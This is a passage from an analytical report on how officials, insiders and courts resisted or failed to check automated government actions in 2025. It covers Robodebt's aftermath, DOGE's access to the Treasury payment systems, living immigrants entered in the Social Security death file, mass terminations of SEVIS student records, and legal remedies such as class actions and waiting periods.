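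Withnell and Wilson misled others on purpose, but many of the officials the Public Service Commission interviewed had never seriously asked whether the scheme was legal or fair. They said they had been too busy, or that the question was someone else's responsibility. Doing nothing was easy for them because the system kept sending notices unless someone intervened, whereas the old method would have stopped producing debts if the compliance officers had stopped working.

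Automation therefore explains why the people who handled the files could no longer protect recipients, and the conduct of senior officials explains why the scheme lasted so long. The departments still had plenty of implementation slack, but by then senior officials held most of it. Someone softened the wording of Kimber's email, Human Services did not appeal against tribunal decisions, and Social Services left the Clayton Utz advice in draft. These methods delayed the enforcement of the law against the government, and a caseworker might have used much the same ones to delay an order they opposed.

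The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aimed many of its 57 recommendations at this kind of concealment. It recommended that officials attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, and either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had not. It also called for the publication of important tribunal decisions and for better ways to hear from front-line staff. The government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, which replaced Human Services. Only two dealt directly with automated decisions. They proposed a consistent legal framework, with published rules and a clear route to review, and a body to audit the systems. Neither included a right to have a person look at the decision, which some laws in Canada and the European Union provide.

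## US Treasury and Social Security, 2025: the staff who control access and sign off

Robodebt lasted four years partly because the people who could see that its debts were false had no control over the computer that produced them. In early 2025, by contrast, a few career officials at the US Treasury and the Social Security Administration controlled access to the systems that pay the government's bills and record which residents are alive. The new Trump administration wanted to use those systems to hold back foreign aid and push immigrants out of the country. Several officials objected, and the most senior of them soon lost or left their posts. Sworn declarations in *New York v. Trump* describe events at the Treasury almost day by day. The public record on Social Security is thinner and rests largely on news reports, one whistleblower and the government's own corrections.

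### From an agency's decision to a payment

Most US agencies cannot send money themselves. They decide whom to pay and then instruct the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service to make the payments. In the 2025 fiscal year the bureau made nearly 1.3 billion payments, worth more than $6 trillion, for over 250 federal bodies, according to *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), an internal audit by the Treasury Office of Inspector General.

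Vona Robinson, the career official who oversees these payments, describes the steps in *Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (2025). Suppose the health department owes a charity $50,000 for housing refugees. It sends a payment file to the Payment Automation Manager (PAM), where the file first enters what staff call the landing zone. PAM checks the file and sends back a report on anything that looks improper or fraudulent. One department employee then enters the payment in a second system, the Secure Payment System (SPS), and another, the certifying officer, examines it and certifies that it is legal and correct. PAM processes the payment only after this certification, then passes it to the Federal Reserve, which transfers the money.

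A certifying officer who signs the certificate for an illegal or incorrect payment may have to repay it out of her own pocket. She can ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, for a ruling before she signs, and GAO can excuse her afterwards if she acted in good faith. Treasury officials have a narrower duty. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks* explains that they must pay whatever an agency has certified in proper form, without judging who is entitled to the payment.

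This liability makes certifying officers careful about spending money, but in early 2025 the administration mostly wanted to withhold it. The liability gives officers much less reason to resist an order to withhold money the government owes, because nobody can make them repay money that never left the Treasury.

### The request to hold foreign aid

On his first day in office, President Trump ordered a pause in foreign development aid. Four days later, on the evening of 24 January, Daniel Katz, chief of staff to the incoming Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, emailed David Lebryk. Lebryk had worked at the Treasury for more than 35 years and was running the department until the Senate confirmed Bessent. *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system*, a CNN report by Polantz and Mattingly, bases its account of the exchange on one unnamed source.

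Katz wanted the Treasury to stop automatically processing payment files from the US Agency for International Development (USAID) so that the State Department could check them against the president's order. CNN's article opens by saying that he asked for a halt to all USAID payments, but the passage it quotes concerns a single programme, which supported health systems in poorer countries. Katz also asked for access to the payment system for Thomas Krause, who led the Treasury's new DOGE team. Krause was an unpaid adviser. He confirmed in a sworn declaration that he was still chief executive of a software company (Krause, 2025).

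Lebryk replied that he did not believe the Treasury had "the legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency". He suggested that the State Department withdraw and review the payments itself, mentioned the risk of personal liability, and copied in a Treasury lawyer. Krause answered in the middle of the night that Lebryk should "consider an equal alternative liability" if he did not hold the payments.

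Lebryk had refused openly, in writing and with a lawyer as witness. He announced his departure on 31 January. Two unnamed people told the Associated Press that he retired when Krause and DOGE asked for access to sensitive data (Fortune, 2025). Nobody has testified to the emails in *New York v. Trump*. The officials on the thread did not answer CNN's questions, and Bessent said publicly there had been no "tinkering" with the payment system.

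On 13 February Krause took over the duties of fiscal assistant secretary, Lebryk's former permanent post, which included supervising the bureau. The administration had therefore taken thirteen days to put Krause, whose request Lebryk had resisted, in charge of Lebryk's former staff.

### What the filter did

The emails end at this point, and the later events come from sworn testimony. Robinson declared that on about 26 January the Treasury's leadership approved a process for finding USAID files in the landing zone and flagging them for the State Department. The next day the State Department decided to intercept the files before they reached the Treasury, which was close to what Lebryk had proposed. Robinson gave no reason for the change, so it is unclear whether Lebryk's objection caused it.

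On 31 January the leadership told the bureau to apply the process to four other accounts. One belonged to the Millennium Challenge Corporation, which makes development grants, and three to refugee programmes in the health department. Staff copied each matching file to a folder where State Department officials could review it the same day, while the original was on hold. At first career staff searched for the files by hand and passed them to Marko Elez, the DOGE team's engineer, who had worked for Elon Musk's companies. Elez then helped to automate the search.

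Lebryk had objected to stopping a payment that an agency had already certified. The filter worked in the landing zone, before certification, so that objection did not apply. It also depended on a short list of account codes. Whoever controlled the list could have extended the filter to another programme by adding a code, without the agreement of the staff who had once done the searching.

In practice it did very little. On the morning of 7 February it flagged four payment files for refugee assistance. By two o'clock the State Department had replied that it had no authority over them, and the bureau paid them that day. On 10 February it flagged one payment from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, and the bureau did not make it. Robinson swore that the corporation's certifying official asked for the payment to stop, but the judge later wrote that the State Department asked. Robinson is probably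 right, since she explicitly ruled out the State Department. On her account, the person with the legal duty to approve the payment also withdrew it. It is not known whether anyone had pressured that official.

The DOGE team's filter did not stop any USAID payments. The administration ran the agency and could stop it from sending files. Certification prevents the Treasury from overruling an agency, but it does not protect the people an agency pays if the agency's own leaders decide to stop paying them.

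### One engineer's access

Someone with read access to a payment system can view, copy and print its data. Someone with write access can also add, change or delete data, including the amount of a payment. Changing the program itself requires separate permission to publish new code to the live system.

On 4 February 2025, WIRED's *A 25-Year-Old With Elon Musk Ties Has Direct Access* (Elliott, Mehrotra et al., 2025) cited two unnamed sources who said that Elez could write code on both PAM and SPS. A week later, Joseph Gioeli, the career official responsible for the bureau's technology, gave a different account under oath (*Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli*, 2025). Auditors then spent a year examining access requests and system logs for GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), and their findings differ from both accounts.

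| | WIRED's sources | Gioeli, under oath | GAO, from records and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access to PAM | Yes | No | No |
| Write access to SPS | Yes | Yes, by mistake, found and corrected on 6 February | Yes, by mistake, from 31 January to 1 February |
| Could Elez have used it? | Not stated | He logged in once while he had it, under supervision | No, because he had no login until 5 February |
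| Access to the central accounting system | Not stated | Never set up | Read access from 3 February |

Neither Gioeli nor GAO found that Elez changed any payment data, but they disagree about whether he ever logged in to the system while he had permission to change it. GAO's dates come from the user account's logs, so they are stronger evidence than Gioeli's declaration, which he gave while his staff were still investigating. But the claim that Elez could not have used the account earlier comes from Treasury and bureau officials.

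The mistake happened at a step meant to control access. The requester changed the request several times between read-only and read/write, and the last version before approval asked for read/write. The SPS administrator misunderstood what had been approved. No second person checked the setting against the approval, so one administrator's error was enough to give a newcomer the power to change federal payments.

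Career staff had tried to make the access safer rather than refuse the DOGE team's plan, which Bessent had approved and which called for access to the code and data of every major payment system. They gave Elez a single laptop that recorded his activity, blocked USB drives and cloud storage, and limited him to copies of the code that he could not publish. They also arranged for him to search the live data at quiet times. The Treasury Department told Congress that auditors received similar access, but Gioeli swore that no single person had had such broad access before. He said auditors had received something like it only for systems that did not make payments, and with much less live data.

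Staff used these conditions to narrow an order from above, as a caseworker might once have done, but they wrote the conditions down and their superiors agreed to them. Chance also limited Elez's use of SPS. Gioeli said that scheduling problems delayed Elez's introduction to the system until 5 February. Elez resigned the next day, after reporters found racist posts on his social media account, having used the system only once. Nothing suggests that anyone arranged the delay, although a deliberate one would have looked the same.

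The bureau's monitoring had gaps. On 30 January Elez emailed two DOGE staff at another agency a file with the names of more than 350 people and the amounts USAID had paid them. He had no approval and put the file's password in the same email. The bureau's software did not block the email because staff had set it up mainly to catch personal data leaving the government, not data passing between agencies. The bureau found the email only when it examined his laptop after he had left. Krause had no account of his own and looked over other people's shoulders, so there were no logs tied to him.

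GAO concluded that the bureau had fully applied only five of the 14 security controls it tested. Elez had neither finished his security training nor signed the bureau's rules of behaviour. The Inspector General's audit was more favourable, finding the controls "generally adequate" and no evidence of fraud. The two audits agree on most of the facts but differ in focus. The Inspector General asked whether the system usually worked, and it did, since staff had followed the rules for 19 of the 20 PAM users whose access the audit checked. GAO concentrated on the one user whom political leaders had told the bureau to admit quickly.

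### The injunction and its later changes

Nineteen states sued on 7 February 2025, the day after Elez resigned, arguing that the DOGE team's access put their bank details at risk. On 8 February a judge barred political appointees from the payment systems, and three days later the court made an exception for Bessent and other Senate-confirmed officials. On 21 February Judge Jeannette Vargas's *Opinion and Order* (2025) replaced the earlier order with a preliminary injunction that kept the DOGE team out.

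Vargas found that the Treasury had probably acted arbitrarily by rushing. The president's order had given agencies 30 days to set up their teams, but the Treasury hired Elez after one day and Krause after three. She did not believe the government's claim that it had needed two untrained newcomers to carry out the pause in foreign aid. She praised the career staff for doing their best with the time they had.

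The states had also asked her to stop the Treasury from building any process, automated or manual, to flag and pause payments for improper reasons. She refused because their lawyers had told her that their case was about access to bank information, not blocked funding. The injunction therefore restricted who could enter the system but left the government free to build the filter with other staff. An order in a separate Rhode Island case limited the use of the filter, and Robinson swore that the bureau had stopped applying it to payments that order covered.

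The government then satisfied the court in stages. On 7 March Vargas exempted one software application. The Treasury filed 12 declarations about the training and vetting of Ryan Wunderly, who had taken over Elez's role, and on 11 April she allowed him access. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated 27 May, she allowed access to Krause and three others. She did not want the court to act as the department's "de facto human resources officer", so she also let the Treasury give future team members access without asking her, provided that they had the same training and vetting as other staff, were lawfully hired Treasury employees and reported to Treasury officials.

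For a few months, then, a judge whom the administration could not dismiss was a clearance point for each new person. She gave up that role once the Treasury had a proper procedure. This was reasonable, because the law allowed her to correct a careless process but not to choose the department's engineers. The procedure makes it harder to bring in someone untrained overnight, but it does not prevent a trained and vetted employee from carrying out an unlawful instruction.

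The government appealed on 31 July. The injunction was still in force in its looser form that November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. By March 2026 the states were arguing in their *Brief for State Appellees* (2026) that the appeal no longer mattered because DOGE had disbanded.

### Living people in the death file

DOGE soon rehired Elez at the Social Security Administration, according to PYMNTS's *DOGE Staffer Reportedly Broke Treasury Data-Sharing Rules*. Michelle King, the agency's acting commissioner, had already left in mid-February 2025 after resisting the DOGE team's demands for records, news organisations reported. Her acting chief of staff, Tiffany Flick, later described the demands under oath in a lawsuit that unions brought in Maryland. The White House replaced King with Leland Dudek, a much more junior official who had helped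 DOGE against his superiors' wishes. Because it could promote a willing insider, the White House did not need to find an outsider with the right technical knowledge.

In April, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported that the Social Security Administration had entered more than 6,000 living immigrants in its death file. The government, banks and other businesses use the file to stop dealing with dead people's Social Security numbers. Someone listed by mistake can lose wages, benefits and a bank account at once. The administration had cancelled these immigrants' permission to be in the country, and the White House said cutting off their money would encourage them to leave. Officials claimed the immigrants were criminals or suspected terrorists but did not publish evidence for each name.

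A caseworker who wanted to cut off 6,000 people in the ordinary way would have needed the help of thousands of employers and banks, many of whom would have asked why. The agency instead changed one field in a shared record. The employers and banks all acted on it because they believed the people were dead, so they did not know there was a policy and had no order to refuse.

Greg Pearre, a senior executive who ran a large part of the agency's technology staff, did object. The *Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that he told DOGE's representatives the plan was illegal and cruel and might declare the wrong people dead. Two days after the agency made the entries, security guards walked him out of his office. Because the entries went ahead despite his objection while he was still in his job, either somebody below him made them or the new leaders found a way around him, but the reports do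 not establish which.

The agency regularly corrects false death records, because clerical errors put living people in the file every year. The person usually has to go to a local office with identification, which an immigrant who fears arrest has good reason to avoid.

### Borges and the copied database

On 26 August 2025 Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, sent a whistleblower disclosure to Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees who report wrongdoing. He alleged that DOGE staff had copied the agency's main file of Social Security records into a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The file holds the names, birth details and Social Security numbers of more than 300 million people.

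According to the disclosure, the agency's security staff had rated the plan as high risk. It went ahead because two officials associated with DOGE, who by then were or had been chief information officer, approved it, and one of them accepted the risk in writing. The sign-off step still existed, but the people who wanted the copy had also acquired the authority to approve it, so they could ignore the security staff's assessment.

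Borges held one of the agency's most senior data posts, yet he said he had learned of the project from colleagues and could not get clear answers about it. The agency denied that anyone had compromised the data and said it was in a long-established environment closed to the internet. Borges had warned of a risk, while the agency was denying a somewhat different charge, that the data had already leaked. No public evidence shows that an outsider obtained the copy. Borges resigned three days after his disclosure, saying the agency had made his position impossible.

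The government's assurances looked weaker in January 2026, when the Justice Department told the court in the Maryland case that some of its earlier statements had been wrong. The judge there had restricted the DOGE team's access in March 2025, partly on the basis of sworn testimony about what its members were doing, and the Supreme Court had lifted her later injunction in June. The government now admitted that:

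- Team members had shared data through an outside company's server that the agency had not approved, and the agency could not tell what they had put there.
- One of them had sent DOGE staff outside the agency a locked file that probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. The agency had been unable to open it.
- A team member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to look for voter fraud and overturn election results. The agency had seen no evidence that the group received any data.

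These corrections show that officials had given a court false assurances about the same team, apparently without knowing they were false. The Supreme Court had ruled seven months before the corrections. Because the corrections concern the spring of 2025, they do not prove what Borges alleged about the summer.

### Twenty-one resignations

The president had created DOGE by renaming the US Digital Service, a White House unit of technologists that repaired government websites and software. In February 2025 the administration dismissed about 40 of its staff. On 25 February another 21, roughly a third of the remaining staff, resigned together. In a joint letter to the White House chief of staff, obtained by the Associated Press, the engineers, designers and data scientists wrote that they would not use their skills "to compromise core government systems", endanger people's data or dismantle public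 services. They also said that soon after the inauguration visitors had questioned them about their politics, and that some of these visitors had not given their names.

Musk replied that they were holdovers from the Democrats and that he would have dismissed them anyway. His claim about their motives is unproven, but he was probably right that the administration did not need them. DOGE had brought its own engineers, so the work went on. The resignation mainly showed the public what experienced people thought of that work, and it left 21 fewer people inside to witness it.

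### What the remaining insiders could do

Technologists could see far more than a caseworker could. A Treasury database administrator could check the logs to find out what Elez had searched for, and one of Borges's colleagues could notice a copy of the whole country's records. But logs help only if someone reads them in time, and more than a week after Elez left, the Treasury could not tell Vargas whether Elez had emailed confidential data outside the department.

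The staff could delay very little. Lebryk's objection may have diverted the USAID request for a day or two, the career staff's precautions took about a week, and King lasted less than a month. The administration could fill each of their posts with somebody else, so a refusal led to another attempt, as in Oakland, and the administration found a willing replacement almost at once. The court in New York caused the longest delay, keeping the DOGE team out of the payment systems for two months, and was the only obstacle the administration could not replace.

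The insiders' expertise protected them less than Lentz's would have protected him in the Netherlands. The Treasury's systems were at least as complicated as his registers, but Elez could search for four account codes without understanding all of the systems. The people who kept the systems running stayed at work, and the newcomers needed their help only to gain access.

Disclosure was the insiders' strongest power. The states sued three days after WIRED published its story, relying largely on press reports, and had a court order the next day. Moving that quickly meant relying on some reports that were wrong. For example, the states alleged that DOGE might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system, and the government later produced evidence against this. Vargas decided the case on officials' sworn statements, but without the leaks there might have been no lawsuit to compel those statements.

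Disclosure was also almost the only thing insiders could still do covertly. Nobody has publicly identified CNN's source or WIRED's. An administrator who refused an access request had to leave a ticket unanswered under their own name, and changing what Elez could see would have left a record in the same logs his supervisors were reading. Administrators could still claim to be busy or pretend to misread a confusing request. That might work once, for a few days, and would be worth the risk only if a lawyer or journalist could use the time.

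## US student status records, 2025: mass terminations and the courts

When an official delays an unlawful order, the delay usually helps only if a court acts in the meantime. In the spring of 2025, ICE terminated the immigration records of about 5,500 foreign students in a few weeks, and there is no public evidence that anyone inside the government slowed the work. Students still won their first court order within days, and about a month after the terminations began, the government agreed to restore the records. On 15 March, by contrast, the government flew 137 Venezuelans towards a prison in El Salvador while a judge was still hearing their case, and it did not need automation to do this. The courts had more success with the students, mainly because ICE could reverse the database changes.

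### What a terminated record does

ICE tracks foreign students in an online database called the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS). Universities enter each student's course, enrolment and graduation date. The database records a student's status, which is her permission to stay and study. Her visa is a separate document that lets her travel into the country, and it can expire halfway through a degree without affecting her right to finish.

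In March 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Mansi Bushireddy, a computer science graduate from India, in a *Memorandum Opinion* that explained what a termination does. The State Department's manual treats SEVIS as the definitive record of student status. On its website, Homeland Security tells students whose records ICE has terminated for a violation to apply for reinstatement or leave the United States immediately. These students also lose permission to work. Government lawyers argued that they were still in the country lawfully. Sooknanan asked why, in that case, ICE had bothered to terminate thousands of records.

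In another case, a government lawyer said that the effect of a termination depended on the university, which might stop the student from attending classes. As with the Social Security death file, a change to one field in a shared record left other institutions to act on it, so ICE did not need to send officers to students' homes.

ICE had rarely used this power on its own initiative. A government witness told Sooknanan that the office in charge of SEVIS had initiated about six terminations in 2024. He said these were for emergencies, such as a student threatening to kill a teacher. Under the regulations, a student loses her status if she is convicted of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year.

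### From 1.3 million names to 5,500 terminations

The fullest account of the operation comes from Andre Watson, a career official who led the national security division of ICE's investigative arm. Judge Ana Reyes questioned him on 29 April 2025 in the case of Akshar Patel, a student in Texas. His answers are in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025). Watson's staff called the work the Student Criminal Alien Initiative, but nobody had written down what it was. The initiative began in mid-March, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*.

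Staff ran just under 1.3 million student names in batches against the National Crime Information Center, an FBI index that includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. The search produced more than 16,000 hits. After checking that the hits referred to the same people as the student records, staff sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department on daily spreadsheets. The State Department revoked more than 3,000 visas and found that the other students' visas had already expired. It sent the lists back, and ICE terminated the students' status records.

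The witness in Bushireddy's case, who worked for the government, estimated that there had been about 5,500 terminations by early May. Reason put the number at about 4,700, while New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the government would restore only about 1,200 records. The witness's estimate is the most reliable because he was describing his own employer's work.

Watson said that 10 to 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, did the search and checks in two to three weeks. In 1941, Jacobus Lentz needed a thousand town halls and about four months to register 160,820 people. If the federal employees worked full time on the initiative, they spent 800 to 2,400 hours on it. That is two to seven seconds for each name in the search, or three to nine minutes for each hit if they examined only hits, so they probably had time to read the entries.

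The decision to terminate was much faster. On 1 April, at 4:58 p.m., Watson emailed the State Department a list of 735 students, including Patel. The State Department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day. Fifteen minutes later, an ICE division chief ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone on the list. That left 1.2 seconds per student, so the division chief could not have considered each case and probably did not try to.

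The emails also show that ICE went further than the State Department had asked. The State Department had requested termination only for the students without valid visas. For the others, it asked how ICE wanted it to prioritise revoking their visas. The division chief had time to narrow the action but ordered terminations for both groups. Watson testified that the State Department had told ICE to terminate both, which may be true of other lists but not of this one.

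### What the staff checked

Reyes said there had been no process, just one email with names and another with instructions to get rid of them all. This was a little unfair to Watson's staff, who had sorted the hits by charge and outcome, which Watson called a case-by-case review. AIP could not establish whether the sorting had spared anyone.

Patel's student status record was terminated even though his entry said "case dismissed". Texas police had stopped him for speeding and cited him for reckless driving, and he had told government agencies about the citation at least twice. Bushireddy's record was also terminated, although her entry had the word "DISMISSED" beside a shoplifting charge. After her arrest, she had taken an awareness course and done community service.

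The matching was accurate. A later quality check found 23 false matches, about 0.4 percent of the names that ICE had sent to the State Department. Staff had carefully checked that each student was the person listed in the crime index, but not whether the student had done anything that could end their status. More reviewers or better software would not have helped much without that second check.

The design of a form may have made the harm worse. To terminate a record, staff have to choose a reason from a drop-down list. In Patel's case somebody chose "otherwise failing to maintain status", which gives the student no grace period before leaving. Johnny Walker, the government's lawyer, conceded that this was not the best description. He guessed, without first-hand information, that somebody had picked it because it was the only option with a box for entering the criminal-records match. He did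 not know whether that person was an employee or a contractor.

The court records do not show that anyone refused or delayed the work. Several people could have refused, including the division chief, the officials who ran SEVIS, and John Armstrong, who led the State Department's consular bureau. Some could probably have delayed it without anyone noticing, because the lists went back and forth for at least three weeks.

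### How the courts caught up

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | ICE terminates the record of the student who later brings the lead case in California |
| 4 April | ICE terminates Bushireddy's record |
| 10 April | A New Hampshire judge orders the government to restore the status of Xiaotian Liu, a doctoral student at Dartmouth |
| 17 April | Judges in California and Washington issue restraining orders for other students |
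| 25 April | The government says it will reactivate the records of the students who sued and others like them |
| 26 April | ICE issues a new policy on terminations |
| 22 May | Judge Jeffrey White in California issues a nationwide injunction |
| 22 August | White narrows the injunction but keeps it nationwide |
| February–July 2026 | Judges in Washington rule for Patel, Bushireddy and other students |

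A federal judge announced her decision to reverse the revocation of Dartmouth student Liu's status five days after he lost it, and issued the order the next day. The ACLU of New Hampshire's *Liu v. Secretary of Department of Homeland Security* gives the order's terms. Valley News's *Federal judge reverses student status revocation for Dartmouth student* reports that Liu's lawyer said this was the first relief he knew of from any federal court. The government's general reversal of the terminations came 15 days after the order.

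About 60 lawsuits were under way by the end of April. New Hampshire Public Radio cited an estimate by Inside Higher Ed that roughly 290 students, or about 5 percent of those affected, were fighting their terminations in court. The rest recovered their records without suing. Rulings for individual students protected only those students, but together they made the policy very hard to defend, because the government had to justify it in dozens of courtrooms at once. In Bushireddy's case, the government's record consisted of a handful of emails and several pages of a redacted spreadsheet.

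Reyes wanted to avoid blocking the whole policy and pressed the two sides to agree on wording that would protect Patel. White went much further, issuing an injunction that barred the government from arresting the affected students, moving them elsewhere or taking away their restored records again while the case continued, AP reported in *Federal judge blocks immigration authorities from revoking international students’ legal status* (2025). He wanted students to be able to work and study "without the threat of re-termination hanging over their heads", as quoted by Law & Crime.

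The government appealed in July, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. It also told judges across the country that the individual cases were pointless because ICE had reactivated the records. Almost all of the judges disagreed. Sooknanan pointed out that the new policy let ICE terminate a record on "evidence" of a violation without limiting what could count as evidence. In *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia responded "Horsefeathers!" to the claim that a terminated record did not end a student's status. He ruled on 9 July 2026, 15 months after ICE terminated Manoj Mashatti's record, though the restraining order had protected Mashatti within about two weeks of the termination.

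### What restoring a record undid

ICE backdated the restored records to the day of termination, so that officially the students had never lost their status. But it could not delete the event history, so any official who opens one of these records will still see the termination.

White found that the reactivation could not make up for the disruption to students' education and jobs. The harm depended partly on timing. Patel had his last exam in early May and was due to graduate on May 15. He was attending classes in April only because Reyes had issued a restraining order. Many students had paid lawyers to reverse a decision that ICE could have avoided by writing to them first. Reyes said that if someone had warned Patel, his lawyers would have explained that he was in status.

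The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked as part of the initiative. A student with a restored record but no visa may stay and finish her degree, but if she goes home for a visit, she must get a new visa before she can return. Courts seldom review a consulate's refusal. A restored record would also have done little for students who had already left as instructed and no longer had a valid visa.

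Some of this may still be reversible. The Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration, a group of university leaders, challenged both the visa revocations and the terminations. Judge Patti Saris of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts let most of the case proceed and held that courts could review the government's actions (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*). She issued the ruling, *Memorandum and Order*, on 20 March 2026, nearly a year after the first terminations.

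### The flights of 15 March

President Trump had signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets the president detain and remove citizens of a hostile nation during a war or invasion. He applied it to Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. On the morning of Saturday 15 March 2025, Judge James Boasberg in Washington barred the government from removing five men who had sued. He scheduled a hearing for 5 p.m. that day to consider everyone else covered by the proclamation.

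Two planes left Texas during a break in the hearing. At about 6:45 p.m. Boasberg told the government's lawyers that any plane carrying people covered by the case had to turn back, and he issued a written order about forty minutes later. The two planes flew on to El Salvador. A third took off minutes after the written order, though the government said that plane carried only people being removed under other laws.

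This operation needed guards, pilots, a charter company and a foreign government willing to imprison the passengers. Any of them could have refused, but the planes still left. Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, later said in a whistleblower disclosure that he had warned officials that evening to comply with Boasberg's order. The department fired him the month after the flights. By then he had acknowledged to another judge that the government had sent one passenger, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, to El Salvador by mistake.

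Boasberg acted within hours, whereas students waited days or weeks for a court. His order barred the government from using the Act to remove Venezuelans still in US custody, but it did not help the men already on the planes, because the government said it could not, or would not, bring them back. On 7 April the Supreme Court threw out the order, ruling that the detainees should have sued in the district where the government was holding them. It also said that the government must give people notice before removing them under the Act. El Salvador kept the men from the planes in prison until 18 July, when it released them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange. Abrego Garcia returned to the United States on 6 June, 83 days after his removal, following a Supreme Court ruling in his favour.

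On 15 March the government needed less than two hours to complete an action that was hard to reverse. The students had longer, because the government still controlled SEVIS and everyone in it was within reach of a US court. Many of them could still have suffered permanent harm in April by missing an exam or losing a job. Automation made this danger worse because thousands of people started running out of time at about the same moment.

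In April 2025 a court did stop removals in time. The government gave Venezuelans at a detention centre in Texas about a day's notice that it would remove them under the same Act. Their lawyers went to the Supreme Court, which blocked the removals at around one in the morning on 19 April, before any plane had left. The justices later called such short notice inadequate, but it gave the lawyers enough time to get the order.

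### Fewer nationwide injunctions, more class actions

White's injunction protected thousands of people who had not sued. Five weeks later, on 27 June 2025, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* made such orders much harder to justify. The case concerned an executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Court held, six to three, that federal judges probably have no general power to issue injunctions protecting everyone a policy affects, and that an injunction should go no further than necessary to give the people who sued complete relief.

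If courts in April 2025 could have granted relief only to plaintiffs, about 290 students might have recovered their records while more than 5,000 waited for the government to reverse the terminations. The government might have done so anyway, since it reversed them before Judge White issued his nationwide injunction. But it would have been under less pressure if it had known that losing to one student could not block the whole policy.

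The decision left two other routes open. One is the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an unlawful agency action. The Supreme Court expressly left the question of setting aside agency actions undecided. The government argued that *CASA* also ruled out White's nationwide order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *J.C. v. Noem*. White disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, and Denying, in Part Motions to Stay* (2025), because the students had sued under that Act. He allowed ICE to arrest students based on new information unrelated to the terminations, but he kept the ban on undoing the reinstatements.

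The other route is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Opponents of the citizenship order immediately brought one, and on 10 July, 13 days after *CASA*, a New Hampshire judge provisionally recognised a class of affected children and blocked the order for all of them. Courts can also protect a proposed class before deciding whether to recognise it, as the Supreme Court did for the detainees in Texas.

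Automation can make a class action easier to win. The members of a class must share a legal question that a court can answer for all of them at once. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart as a class, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotions, possibly for different reasons. ICE applied one test to everyone, so its lawyers would have struggled to argue that each termination was different. They could have made that argument if thousands of caseworkers had each terminated a few students' records.

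In 2022 the Supreme Court held that Congress had barred lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against the way the government applies the main detention and deportation sections of immigration law. The New York injunction against ICE's no-release policy would therefore be much harder to obtain now. The bar does not apply to student records, which come under other sections.

### When the dispute is about money

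A court that can restore a student's record may be unable to restore a grant. In 2025, two Supreme Court orders, both decided 5–4, sent many grant disputes to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. The first, on 4 April, concerned teacher-training grants. The majority said that a district court probably could not order the government to keep paying under an agreement, even if the plaintiffs claimed that the government had broken administrative law.

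The second order, issued on 21 August, involved about $783 million in medical research grants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote for a compromise. A district court could review the policy on which grants to cancel, but researchers who wanted the money would have to go to the Court of Federal Claims. They might therefore defeat the policy in district court and still have to start a new case to get the money.

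The Court of Federal Claims can award money at the end of a case, but it can seldom order an agency to keep a programme going in the meantime. Suppose a laboratory loses a $600,000 grant and wins all of it back two years later. By then its technicians have found other jobs and its samples may be useless. An official cancelling grants from a spreadsheet could therefore cause lasting damage more easily than one terminating student records the same way, even though a payment looks easy to reverse. This matters for the humanities grants that officials cancelled in 2025.

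### Waiting periods and automatic stays

One remedy would be a mandatory delay before mass decisions take effect. Congress could, for example, require ICE to give each student 14 days' notice before terminating more than 50 records in any month. With that notice, lawyers could have obtained orders for at least some students before anyone lost a job, since the New Hampshire court took only six days to help Liu. Patel could have sent proof that his case had been dismissed. ICE could still have acted immediately against a student who threatened to kill a teacher, because its usual six or so terminations a year would fall far below the limit.

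The limit would have to count all terminations in a month, because ICE sent names to the State Department in daily lists and an agency could otherwise avoid the rule by keeping each list short. A general waiting period would also slow useful decisions, such as approving thousands of overdue benefits, so it should cover only decisions that take something away. It would still delay some lawful decisions, but two weeks seems acceptable when the government can't cite an emergency.

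An automatic stay would stop an action as soon as someone filed a case, before a judge read it. Bankruptcy law already works this way. When a person files for bankruptcy, most creditors must stop trying to collect unless the court gives them permission to continue. In May 2025 the federal court in Maryland adopted a short automatic stay for detained immigrants. If a detainee challenged his detention, the government could not remove him until the afternoon of the second business day after he filed. The Justice Department sued all the court's judges over this order, and a judge from Virginia dismissed the suit in August.

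Two days would give a judge enough time to hold a first hearing and would burden the government little. But a stay of this kind protects only people who manage to file. If it had covered student records in April 2025, it would have helped only the 5 percent who sued. Extending it to everyone affected would solve that problem but let any opponent of a lawful policy suspend it by filing in court. Ending the stay after a few days unless a judge extended it would reduce the harm.

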